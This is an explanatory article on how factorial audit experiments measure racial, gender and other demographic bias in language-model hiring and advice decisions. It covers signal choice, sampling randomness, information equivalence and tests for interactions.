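# Factorial audit experiments for measuring demographic bias in language-model decisions, and how random outputs affect their statistics

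## Audit experiments and how they are applied to language models

An audit experiment measures discrimination by sending decision-makers applications that differ in a signal of race, gender or another trait, and comparing their decisions. In a correspondence audit, the applicants are fictitious and the decision-maker sees only their written applications. Social scientists and government agencies have used this design for about fifty years to study hiring, housing and other settings. A factorial audit varies two or more traits at once to measure the effect of each trait and of their combinations. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied the method to large language models, which are programs that take in text, such as a job posting and a résumé, and write a reply, such as "yes" or a score out of five.

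Audits matter now partly because courts have begun to consider whether screening software discriminates. On 22 June 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, mostly refused to dismiss the latest claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action over Workday's AI screening tools. Workday denies the allegations (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Lin will hear argument on 9 March 2027 on whether the case may go ahead as a class action (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

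### The audit of employers

In older audits of American employers, researchers trained pairs of actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, and sent both to interview for the same job. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) point out in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* that no two actors match in everything an employer might notice, that the actors know what the study is about and may behave accordingly, and that the cost keeps samples small. Their study instead used paper résumés, which researchers had previously used mainly in the United Kingdom.

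Between July 2001 and May 2002, researchers sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. The jobs were in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. Most advertisements got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. One stronger and one weaker résumé, picked at random, had a distinctively Black name such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. The other two had names such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. The researchers counted callbacks, meaning phone calls or emails inviting the applicant to an interview.

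Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black-sounding names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. The researchers estimated that this gap of 3.2 percentage points equaled the effect of about eight extra years of work experience. They also varied résumé quality alongside the name, so they could test whether the effect of one depended on the other. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding names.

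The gap in callbacks came from a small share of employers. About 83 percent of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Employers favoured the white-sounding names at 8.4 percent of the advertisements and the Black-sounding names at 3.5 percent. The four résumés sent for each advertisement differed in more than their names, so a single outcome does not prove much about that employer, and the evidence of bias comes from the averages across advertisements.

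Those averages support a causal reading because the names were assigned at random. In survey data, a racial gap might reflect some qualification that employers saw but the survey left out. In the experiment, chance alone decided whether a given résumé went out as Emily's or as Lakisha's, so across thousands of résumés the two groups ended up nearly alike. Average experience, for example, was 7.86 years under white-sounding names and 7.83 under Black-sounding ones. Random assignment balances qualities that nobody measured in the same way. Only the name differed systematically between the groups, so the gap came from either the name or chance. Researchers can calculate from the assignment procedure how large a gap chance would usually produce, and the observed gap of 3.2 percentage points was far larger.

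The experiment measured how a name affects callbacks, which is narrower than how race affects employment. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that some employers may not have noticed the names, that many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names, and that the study did not measure hiring or wages.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran the experiment at a much larger scale to learn which companies discriminate. They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies, sampling up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They planned to send each job four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. They also randomised signals of sex, age, sexual orientation, gender identity and political leaning.

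Employers contacted 24 percent of these applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9 percent of the contact rate for Black names. In the 2004 study, white-sounding names had drawn 50 percent more callbacks. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased, and that a high overall contact rate may also shrink the proportional gap. The 20 percent of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and its standard deviation across companies was 2.7 percentage points.

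### From faxed résumés to prompts

Auditing a language model requires few changes to this procedure. The auditor starts with a set of cases, each an application, file or vignette with no demographic signal. The auditor writes a case into a prompt, the text that the model receives, along with an instruction such as "decide whether to advance this candidate". The auditor then adds a signal to the text, usually a name but sometimes a pronoun or a stated identity. The auditor records the model's reply as a decision or a score, then repeats the process with a different signal in the same place.

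For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. Each prompt contained the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, with instructions to write a summary of the candidate and then give ratings from 1 to 5, the last of them an overall hiring recommendation.

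The researchers first compared the ratings that one model, GPT-3.5, gave to the actual applicants. Selection rates differed somewhat by race and gender, depending on where they set the passing score, but the comparison, like survey data, could not separate bias in the model from differences in qualifications. So they rewrote every application in eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, changing names, pronouns and other clues, and had eight models rate them. Most of the models rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the white ones.

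Other early audits found disparities in different directions. Gaebler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tamkin and colleagues that found disparities like their own, and studies by Veldanda and colleagues (2023) and Haim and colleagues (2024) that found disparities in the opposite direction. A later paper, however, describes the Veldanda study as having found no detectable bias by race or gender. The models in these audits are now several generations old, so the studies are of interest mostly for their methods.

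The later paper, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), stays closer to the field experiments. It uses pairs of invented candidates who are identical except that one has a Black-associated name and the other a white-associated name, and matches them to about 6,000 real job postings. Fourteen models were prompted to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no". Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

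For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the set, about 94 percent of the pairs got the same answer under both names. Only the white-associated name got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-associated name did in 443. The difference, 510 of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. This is almost exactly the headline gap reported by Kline and colleagues, although Gao and colleagues compare it with a narrower estimate of 1.6 points. However, one model is not a sample of employers, and the thirteen newer models all showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black-associated names, the largest being 3.0 points.

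### Potential outcomes, factors and cells

Suppose an auditor has four cases, A to D, and a prompt that requires a yes or no answer. The auditor varies two factors, signalled race and signalled gender, each with two levels. Each combination of levels is called a cell, so this design has four cells, and a design with K two-level factors has 2^K. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Case | White-associated, male | White-associated, female | Black-associated, male | Black-associated, female |
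|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of yes | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Each entry is a potential outcome, the answer the case would receive in that cell, whether or not anyone tests it. Case A is strong enough to get a yes under any name, while case D gets a no under every name. Case B gets a no only under a Black-associated male name, and case C gets a yes only under a white-associated female name.

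The factorial effect of signalled race is the change in decisions when the race signal changes, averaged over the levels of gender. The two Black-associated cells average (0.25 + 0.50)/2 = 0.375, and the two white-associated cells average (0.50 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625. The effect is 0.375 − 0.625 = −0.25, a decrease of 25 percentage points.

An auditor of employers never has the whole table. If each case can be sent only once, in one cell, the auditor observes four of the sixteen entries and has to estimate the effect from those. There are 24 ways to randomly assign one case to each cell. Five of them give an estimated race effect of −1, six give −0.5, ten give 0, two give +0.5 and one gives +1. The average of all 24 is −0.25, the true value. Random assignment guarantees that this average is correct, but a single experiment can be far off. Most experiments with four cases would mislead, though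 few with thousands would. A formula by the statistician Jerzy Neyman lets an auditor estimate the spread of possible results from the one experiment actually run.

All of this concerns only cases A to D. They form a finite population, meaning a fixed list of cases. Finite-population inference estimates the effect for that list, with random assignment as the only source of chance. An auditor may instead want to know about a wider population, such as all the applications that a school district will receive next year. Statisticians often call this a "super-population", and Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) has a chapter on the relation between the two kinds of population.

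The uncertainty in an audit's result depends on which cases the result is meant to cover. If the model's answers were fixed, an auditor who filled in all sixteen entries would know the effect for the four cases exactly, but would still know very little about next year's applicants. To apply the result to them, the auditor would need either cases drawn from the wider population in a known way or an argument that the cases resemble that population. An audit therefore needs to state its target quantity, the exact number it tries to estimate, along with the cases, settings and model to which that number refers.

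### Temperature and sampling

A language model's answer to the same prompt can ordinarily vary, whereas the table so far has one fixed answer in each entry. A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. The temperature setting, which users can often change, controls how strongly the draw favours the tokens with the highest scores.

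For a reply that can only be "yes" or "no", with scores s(yes) and s(no) and temperature T, the rule is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(yes) − s(no)] / T)).

If a prompt has a 0.70 chance of producing a yes at a temperature of 1, the same token scores give a chance of 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.60 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature falls towards zero, the chance approaches 1. At zero, the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

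The decision probability is the chance that the model answers yes to a given prompt under given settings, and a draw is one answer to one prompt. If the model writes something before it decides, such as the summaries that Gaebler and colleagues requested, each token of that text is also sampled at random, so the decision probability is an average over all the texts the model might have written.

Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and describe the resulting decisions as deterministic. At that setting, the decisions are deterministic only if the model computes the same scores every time it receives the same prompt, which has to be tested.

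### What changes when the decision-maker is a model

A language model can receive the same case in every cell of the experiment, a design known as full crossing. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under four names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four different résumés to each advertisement and varied the fonts and layouts. Gaebler and colleagues could give each model all eight versions of every application, 6,408 files in all, and compare versions of the same application. Full crossing removes the chance variation in which case lands in which cell, but the standard statistics for these experiments are based on that variation.

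Separate calls to a model also share no information, so the answer for case B in one cell cannot depend on what the auditor sent for case C. An employer who receives four invented résumés, however, may compare them, so the response to one can depend on the others. For example, an employer with a single interview slot who has already phoned Emily has less reason to phone Lakisha. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore had to check that their result stayed significant once they allowed for callbacks being correlated within an employer. Model answers lose this independence if the auditor lists several candidates in one prompt or works through a product that stores earlier conversations.

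Finally, a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. An employer might also have decided differently on another day, but that decision can't be repeated, and the usual analysis treats it as the only possible one. With a model, the auditor can send the identical prompt again and sometimes get a no instead of a yes. For such a model, the entries in the table are probabilities of a yes, perhaps 0.7 instead of 1, and the auditor sees only yes-or-no decisions drawn with those probabilities.

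## Choosing the cases and the demographic signals

Before sending any prompts, an auditor has to choose the cases and the words that will signal each group. Both choices help define the quantity the audit estimates. Changing either one can change the size of the measured gap, and sometimes its direction, even with the same model.

### Cases that can change their answer

In the four-case table above, the race effect of −25 percentage points comes entirely from cases B and C, where a Black-associated name lowers the share of yes answers by 50 points. The answers for A and D never change. An auditor would therefore report a gap of 50 points after testing only B and C, or no gap after testing only A and D.

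The formula for P(yes) shows why a signal's influence is hard to detect in clear-cut cases. Suppose a name always lowers the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores by 0.5, and the temperature is 1.

| Score difference without the name | P(yes) without the name | P(yes) with the name | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (borderline) | 0.622 | 0.500 | −12.2 |
| 3 (strong) | 0.953 | 0.924 | −2.8 |
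| 6 (very strong) | 0.998 | 0.996 | −0.2 |

The name shifts the scores by the same amount in all three cases, but it changes the probability of the decision more than 70 times as much in the borderline case as in the very strong one. At a temperature of zero, the name changes the answer only if the score difference starts between 0 and 0.5.

An auditor can find borderline cases by running each file several times without a demographic signal and keeping those that get mixed answers. Each prompt then yields more information, but the audit now estimates the gap among borderline applicants instead of all applicants. If a tenth of applicants are borderline and face a gap of 20 points, while the rest face none, the gap across all applicants is 2 points. Both numbers are correct, so the auditor has to report which one the audit estimates. The auditor must also select cases using a separate run.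 If the auditor keeps the cases whose answers differed between names and then measures the gap in those same answers, the reported gap partly reflects how the cases were selected.

The share of cases whose answers can change also determines how many cases an audit needs. At the rate Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-turbo, about six of 100 pairs would get different answers under the two names. Those six might split four to two, which could easily be chance. With 800 pairs, about 46 would differ, split roughly 31 to 15.

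Turning scores into decisions can hide a gap in the same way. Hardly any of the real applicants in the audit by Gaebler and colleagues scored below 3 out of 5, so a passing score of 3 hid differences between groups that appeared at higher passing scores.

### Real files and invented ones

Real files have the mix of strong, weak and odd applications that a screening tool would process, but researchers must remove the original demographic cues before adding new ones. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, titles and pronouns from their teaching applications, along with details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband or of being a mother. They replaced each real college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random without regard to the signalled race or gender, because a historically Black college or a women's college would itself have signalled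 race or gender.

Invented cases avoid this work. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) used 211 short biographies that could take any name without other changes. The drawback is that the auditor decides how strong each invented person's case is, and therefore how many cases are close to the decision boundary.

An auditor also needs cases in which the signalled trait should make no difference. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, started from 501 questions of the kind users ask chatbots, such as whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and whether an employer or official had broken the law. They used only questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender, so they could treat any gap between groups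 as bias. This criterion rules out, for example, a question about a symptom that calls for different advice for men and women.

They then expanded the set by recombining its parts. For example, the 4,440 health prompts pair 185 symptom descriptions with 24 ways of asking for advice. Prompts that share a symptom description are likely to get similar answers, so the set is closer to 185 cases than to 4,440 as evidence about the range of medical situations.

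### Selecting names

Names are the usual signal because every application has one. An auditor needs names that the decision-maker will associate with the intended group, and population records alone do not guarantee this. As Weinberger (2023) recounts in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people about their candidate names and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately common among Black Americans but which respondents did not see as Black.

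Names also signal social class. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found in a survey experiment that people were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names like Jalen and Nia, so an auditor who picks the names with the strongest racial signal will tend to get those associated with less educated families. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022) reports five surveys with more than 11,000 respondents in total. Americans tended to assume that people with typically Black and Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class, and the pattern persisted when the researchers stated the person's education.

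Auditors of language models often use software to choose names. Gaebler and colleagues trained a classifier on 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter file and used the 20 first-and-last-name pairs that it linked most confidently to each combination of race and gender. Such names give a strong signal, but the most distinctive can be unusual. Tonneau and colleagues took names from three published lists. The white male names from one list include Yitzchok, Kacper and Vasilios, which also suggest Orthodox Jewish, Polish and Greek backgrounds. The Black female names from another include Leticia and Mercedes, which many readers would take as Hispanic.

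An audit with one name per group cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the group. Suppose an auditor compares only Lakisha with Emily. The measured gap is then

gap = (μ_B − μ_W) + (u_Lakisha − u_Emily),

where μ_B and μ_W are the average outcomes across all Black-associated and white-associated names, and each u is the amount by which one name departs from its group's average. More cases make the estimate of this sum more precise, but they never split it into its two parts. More names do help. If names within a group vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the auditor draws m names at random for each group, the part of the gap due to the choice of names has a standard deviation of σ√(2/m). With σ at 3 percentage points, that is 4.2 points for one name per group and 0.9 for twenty. Averaging cannot remove an association that most of the names in a group share, such as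 lower social class.

### The same group under four signals

A prompt can signal a person's group through a name, a stated identity, a dialect, or an earlier conversation with the same user. Researchers have usually picked one of these signals and treated the result as the model's response to the group. Tonneau and colleagues tested that assumption by signalling the same groups (Black and white, male and female) in all four ways across 14.8 million prompts. They used LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

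For names and stated identities, the researchers put a short note about the user before the question. For dialect, which signalled only race, they had a model rewrite the questions in African American Vernacular English. A native speaker checked all 546 translated components and corrected two. For conversation histories, they used real chats from two public datasets that record participants' race and gender.

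To measure the strength of each signal, they asked the models to guess the user's race, with "Black", "White" and "Unknown" as the options. The table shows how often each model guessed "Black" for prompts with a Black signal. The last column shows, in US school grades, how the signal changed the text's reading level, which averaged 6.1 without a signal.

| Signal | LLaMA-3.1 | OLMo2 | GPT-5.2 | Change in reading level |
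|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% | +1.6 |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% | −0.7 |
| Conversation history (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% | +4.5 to +5.1 |

Stated identity is the strongest signal and adds only a few words, but people rarely mention their race when asking about a salary. Dialect and conversation history are closer to how real users reveal their identity, but they change much more of the prompt. Conversation histories lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to between 182 and 288, and made its tone far more positive.

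These figures for names are low compared with those of Gaebler and colleagues, whose models in most cases reported the intended race and gender more than 90 percent of the time. They used full names chosen as strong signals and also changed pronouns and titles, whereas Tonneau and colleagues gave only a first name. An auditor therefore has to check a signal's strength for the particular names, model and prompt used.

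Tonneau and colleagues next measured how similarly different signals shifted the model's answers. For each question, they subtracted the answer without a signal from the average answer with one, then correlated these shifts across questions. For signals of the same race, the correlation was about 0.99 between name lists and 0.92 between the two sets of conversations. It fell to 0.84 between names and stated identities, about 0.7 between conversation histories and other signals, and 0.49 between dialect and other signals. Shifts from Black and white versions of the same signal correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.66 for the same race under different signals. The researchers concluded that how a prompt signals identity affects the answer more than which group it signals.

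Randomness in the answers accounts for some of this pattern. The prompt set contains each question only once without a signal, but 100 times per race for each name list and once per race for dialect. Chance variation in that single baseline answer therefore affects every shift measured for the question. On the yes-or-no questions, even a model that ignored all the signals would show a correlation of about 0.99 between two name lists and about 0.70 between names and dialect. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that the name lists have the same effect. The 0.49 for dialect is lower than the 0.70 expected from chance alone. The conversation histories also appear 100 times per race, so they would correlate with names at about 0.99 if the signals had no effect. Some of the disagreement is therefore real.

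Average answers give stronger evidence because random variation largely cancels out. The researchers ran a sample of prompts through GPT-5.2 five times. The share of users it told to seek medical care ranged from 72 to 92 percent depending on the signal, while the share for any one signal had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points across runs.

The measured bias also depended on the signal. For each signal, the researchers divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users, so that 1 means parity. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least one signal gave a ratio above 1 and another a ratio below 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight of nine. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the racial ratios ran from 0.959 to 1.024, so one auditor could have reported a bias against Black users and another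 a bias in their favour.

Some of these reversals are too small to matter in practice. The racial ratios for GPT-5.2's salary advice ranged from 0.999 to 1.018, and a ratio of 0.999 on a $90,000 salary is a difference of $90. With around a million prompts per signal, even a gap that small can count as a reversal. Tonneau and colleagues also report that a single signal disagreed with the majority of signals 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender. These disagreements include cases where the signal showed parity and most signals showed a gap, and the majority is not necessarily right.

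Törnberg found a much larger reversal on hiring. He asked 19 models whether a person was hireable, among many other judgments. All 19 rated people with Black-associated names hireable more often than people with white-associated names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But when the signal was dialect, all 19 gave that rating less often to self-introductions in African American Vernacular English than to the same content in Standard American English, by 30.5 points on average. The comparison is not exact, because the name test used the 211 biographies and the dialect test used 15 pairs of introductions. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the kind of name bias that auditors look for, but have not addressed less visible signals. This explanation is consistent with his data, but the study did not test it.

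A dialect effect is also harder to interpret than a name effect. Readers may associate the dialect with informality as well as race, and the comparison text is unmarked standard English, not a dialect associated with white speakers. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, OLMo2 never guessed "Black" from the dialect, yet its racial ratios for dialect were among the furthest from parity, at 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 across the three tasks. Evidently, the wording can change a model's answers even when the model does not identify the user as Black if asked.

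Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting each signal's result and the range of results, instead of a single pooled number. They also recommend checking what else each signal changes in the prompt before drawing conclusions about a group.

### Information equivalence

Political scientists met the same difficulty in survey experiments, where researchers change one detail of a story and compare people's reactions. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, define the condition that such a comparison needs. Let Z be the version of the text that respondent i receives, and let B be the respondent's beliefs about everything in the story other than the trait under study. The two versions are information equivalent if

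B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every respondent i.

The text must not change any of the respondents' beliefs except those about the trait. If it does, the measured effect combines the trait's effect with the effects of everything else they inferred, and may not have the same sign as the trait's own effect. Random assignment does not prevent this, because it determines only who reads which version, and the extra inferences come from the text.

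Dafoe and colleagues expect people who are told about one trait to infer others that usually accompany it in the real world. They tested this on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons that was either a democracy or not. Respondents' beliefs differed between the two versions on all ten background features the researchers asked about, such as the country's wealth, religion and alliances. Readers of the "democracy" version more often pictured a rich, mostly white and mostly Christian country. Asking respondents to think about the situation in the abstract did not reduce these differences. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but not on the rest.

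A story in which chance decided the trait worked best. In it, an assassin shot the president of a fragile democracy. The democracy survived if the president lived, and the army took over if he died. Because luck explained the outcome, readers had less reason to infer anything else about the country.

Auditors of racial bias cannot easily copy this solution, because it is hard to imagine an event that assigns someone a race by chance, but they can add details about the person. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which people judged a welfare applicant named either Emily or Latoya. When they added an assessment of the applicant as a worker, people's beliefs about Emily's and Latoya's work experience and criminal convictions became more similar. Their beliefs about whether each woman had grown up poor and would soon have another child still differed.

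A job application already contains many such details, which should leave less room for inference than a two-line story. An auditor can check what a language model still infers by asking it to estimate, say, the applicant's family income under each name. However, Tonneau and colleagues warn that a model's answers may depend on how the question frames the task and may not reveal what drives its decisions. Extra details can also increase the differences in what is inferred. Dafoe and colleagues point out that setting their story in the Middle East would widen the difference in beliefs about religion, because democracy and religion are more closely linked there than in the world as a whole.

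### Whether race can vary alone

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues against the assumption behind information equivalence that race has an effect of its own, which an auditor could isolate by holding everything else fixed. On her view, race is a system of social meanings that grew out of slavery, segregation and other history, and it changes what the rest of an application means. For example, an employer may read the same high school diploma differently depending on the name above it, because segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. The auditor could name a mostly white school on both résumés, or a racially integrated one, but either would mean something different for a Black applicant than for a white one, so she concludes that no credential is neutral with respect to race.

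Kohler-Hausmann still regards audits as valuable evidence of discrimination, but for a different reason. They persuade people who already agree that these applicants, with these credentials, ought to get the same treatment. She gives the example of a man and a woman who apply for jobs in identical skirts. Whether a lower offer rate for the man counts as sex discrimination depends on what one thinks workplaces may fairly expect. By her reasoning, deciding what to hold constant in an audit is a moral judgment as well as a technical one.

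Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, also treat race as a social construction but draw a more practical conclusion. They propose breaking race down into elements, some of which researchers can change or compare. One of their two designs measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue, as an audit does, and the other compares members of the same group who differ in a single element.

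Weinberger objects that a name on a résumé is a signal of race rather than a part of it. Names were useful to Bertrand and Mullainathan for studying racial discrimination because they track race fairly reliably outside the experiment, and the experiment changed them as they would have differed had the applicant been of another race. He compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but can change what buyers are told and see what they offer. This test works even though the value of authenticity is a social convention. Against Kohler-Hausmann, he argues that the social construction of race does not rule out such tests, and that a person's claim of discrimination would be weaker if they would have received the same treatment as a member of another race. He agrees with her that deciding which signals count as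 signals of race requires social and moral judgment.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) continue the dispute by examining the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating people differently because of their race.

Both sides accept that an audit changes only a signal, but they disagree about whether to call the measured gap an effect of race. The gap is the same whichever side is right. Weinberger says that different signals could in principle measure the same effect if they capture the whole route by which the decision-maker detects race. But in the language-model audits by Tonneau and colleagues and by Törnberg, different signals gave different results, which makes it harder to defend calling the gap an effect of race. An auditor can more safely report that replacing one list of names with another, in a given set of files,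 changed the share of yes answers by a given amount.

The narrower wording matters most when an audit finds no gap. Gaebler and colleagues describe a hypothetical screening model that deletes names, pronouns and other obvious signs of group membership before it rates an application. An audit that changed only names would correctly find that names have no effect. The model could still treat groups differently based on what is left, such as a job that mostly women hold or a turn of phrase common in one community. After the researchers removed the obvious signs from their own data, a simple classifier could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately, and the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed. To detect the effects of these remaining signs, an auditor has to vary them too or compare selection rates among real applicants. With real applicants, the auditor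 must again separate bias from differences in qualifications.

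## Crossing and randomising the signals

After choosing the cases and the signals, the auditor decides which signals go on which case. That decision determines how many calls to the model the audit needs and which effects it can separate.

### Reading effects from a table of signs

The auditor marks one level of each factor with a minus and the other with a plus. It doesn't matter which level gets the plus. In the four-case example, the plus stands for Black-associated names and for female names.

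| Cell | Race (R) | Gender (G) | R × G | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated, male | − | − | + | 0.50 |
| White-associated, female | − | + | − | 0.75 |
| Black-associated, male | + | − | − | 0.25 |
| Black-associated, female | + | + | + | 0.50 |

A factor's main effect is the average share of yes answers in the rows with a plus in its column, minus the average in the rows with a minus. This is −0.25 for race, as before, and +0.25 for gender. The R × G column contains the product of the first two signs. The same subtraction using this column gives the interaction, which measures how much the effect of one signal depends on the other. The interaction here is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, because a Black-associated name lowers the share of yes answers by 25 points among both men and women.

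That zero is an average over cases. The interaction is +0.5 in case B and −0.5 in case C, and the two cancel.

*Improved Neymanian analysis for 2^K factorial designs with binary outcomes* (Lu, 2019) gives a rule for building the table with any number of factors, K. The column for factor k has 2^(K−k) minuses, then as many pluses, and repeats this pattern until all 2^K rows are full. Multiplying factor columns row by row gives the interaction columns. The next table adds signalled age (A), with a plus for older applicants, and invented shares of yes answers.

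| R | G | A | RG | RA | GA | RGA | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 50% |
| − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 40% |
| − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 50% |
| − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 40% |
| + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 45% |
| + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 35% |
| + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 45% |
| + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 15% |

In seven of the eight cells, a Black-associated name lowers the share by 5 points, being older lowers it by 10, and gender makes no difference. The share for older Black women is 20 points lower than this pattern predicts. Calculating the effects with the sign columns spreads that one penalty over all seven effects, 5 points to each. The main effects are −10 for race, −5 for gender and −15 for age, and every interaction is −5. An auditor who published only the main effects would report a penalty for women, although gender matters only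 among older Black applicants. Auditors can avoid this by publishing the eight cell shares.

The general formula, as Pashley and Bind (2019) give it in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, is

effect = (1 / 2^(K−1)) × sum over cells of (sign × average outcome in the cell).

With two factors, this formula makes the interaction half the difference between one factor's effects at the two levels of the other. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points under white-sounding names and 0.5 under Black-sounding ones. The difference is −1.8 points, so the interaction is −0.9. In a regression, the interaction coefficient would be −1.8 with levels coded as 0 and 1, or −0.45 with levels coded as −1 and +1, so readers have to check the coding before comparing interactions across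 audits.

### What an intersectional claim needs

An auditor can show that Black women get the fewest yes answers by comparing the separate cells, one for each combination of race and gender. To show that the penalty for being both Black and a woman is larger than the two separate penalties added together, the auditor has to estimate the interaction between race and gender. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described the intersectional experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism" in a 1989 article on Black women and discrimination law.

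Many audits use a weaker test and report an intersectional bias whenever a combination fares worse than each of its traits alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that two ordinary penalties can pass this test. If two traits each carry a 5-point penalty, a person with both loses 10 points, which is more than either penalty alone but exactly their sum.

The researchers built 150 artificial datasets from real model answers, keeping the effect of each trait but removing all interactions. Each dataset had 738 pairs of traits to test. The common test, which judges significance by shuffling the identity labels, flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, all falsely. Shuffling removes every effect of identity, so the test detects whether identity matters at all, rather than whether two traits interact. An additive test, which compares the combined effect of two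 traits with the sum of their separate effects, flagged only 0.09 pairs per dataset. When the researchers added real interactions to the data, the additive test found 84 percent of them, while the common comparison found 32 percent, even with a corrected significance test.

Whether two signals interact also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores starts at 3, either signal alone lowers it by 1, and both together lower it by 2, so the effects on the scores add. At a temperature of 1, the chance of a yes falls from 95.3 percent to 88.1 percent with either signal and to 73.1 percent with both. The loss with both signals is 22.2 points, while the two separate losses add up to 14.4. The extra 7.8 points are a real difference in decisions, but they are not evidence that the model responds specially to the combination.

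### Three ways to assign the signals

An auditor can send each case with one randomly chosen combination of factor levels, send each case with every combination, or draw the level of each factor at random for each prompt.

| Assignment | Calls for 400 cases, two factors | Calls for 400 cases, five factors | What the auditor can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random cell per case | 400 | 400, with 12 or 13 cases per cell | Average effects and interactions |
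| Full crossing | 1,600 | 12,800 | The same, plus the change in each case |
| Independent random levels | Any number | Any number | Average effects of many factors, and interactions in well-filled cells |

Sending each case once requires the fewest queries and suits a product that rejects duplicate applications. However, the auditor can't see whether the model would have answered differently for a particular applicant if the demographic signal had been different.

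Full crossing compares versions of the same case, so differences in strength between cases cancel. Field researchers call such applications matched. *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) works out sample sizes for McNemar's test, which uses the pairs whose two yes-or-no answers differ to test for a gap between the matched groups. Matching helps most when few pairs differ, and only about 6 percent did in the GPT-3.5-turbo audit by Gao and colleagues. If about half of the applications in that audit got a yes, an unmatched comparison with the same number of calls would have had about three times the standard error.

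Assigning traits independently at random lets an auditor vary many at once, but some combinations end up rare. Rahul and colleagues described 10,000 invented Indian people to 13 open models and asked for personality and mental-health ratings. They assigned gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class and caste independently, and 47 combinations of caste and class had fewer than 50 people each, too few to test. So they wrote extra sets of four descriptions that differed only in caste (Brahmin or Dalit) and class (rich or poor working class). In 12 of the 13 models, caste and class interacted more strongly than a pair of small changes the researchers had chosen as a benchmark.

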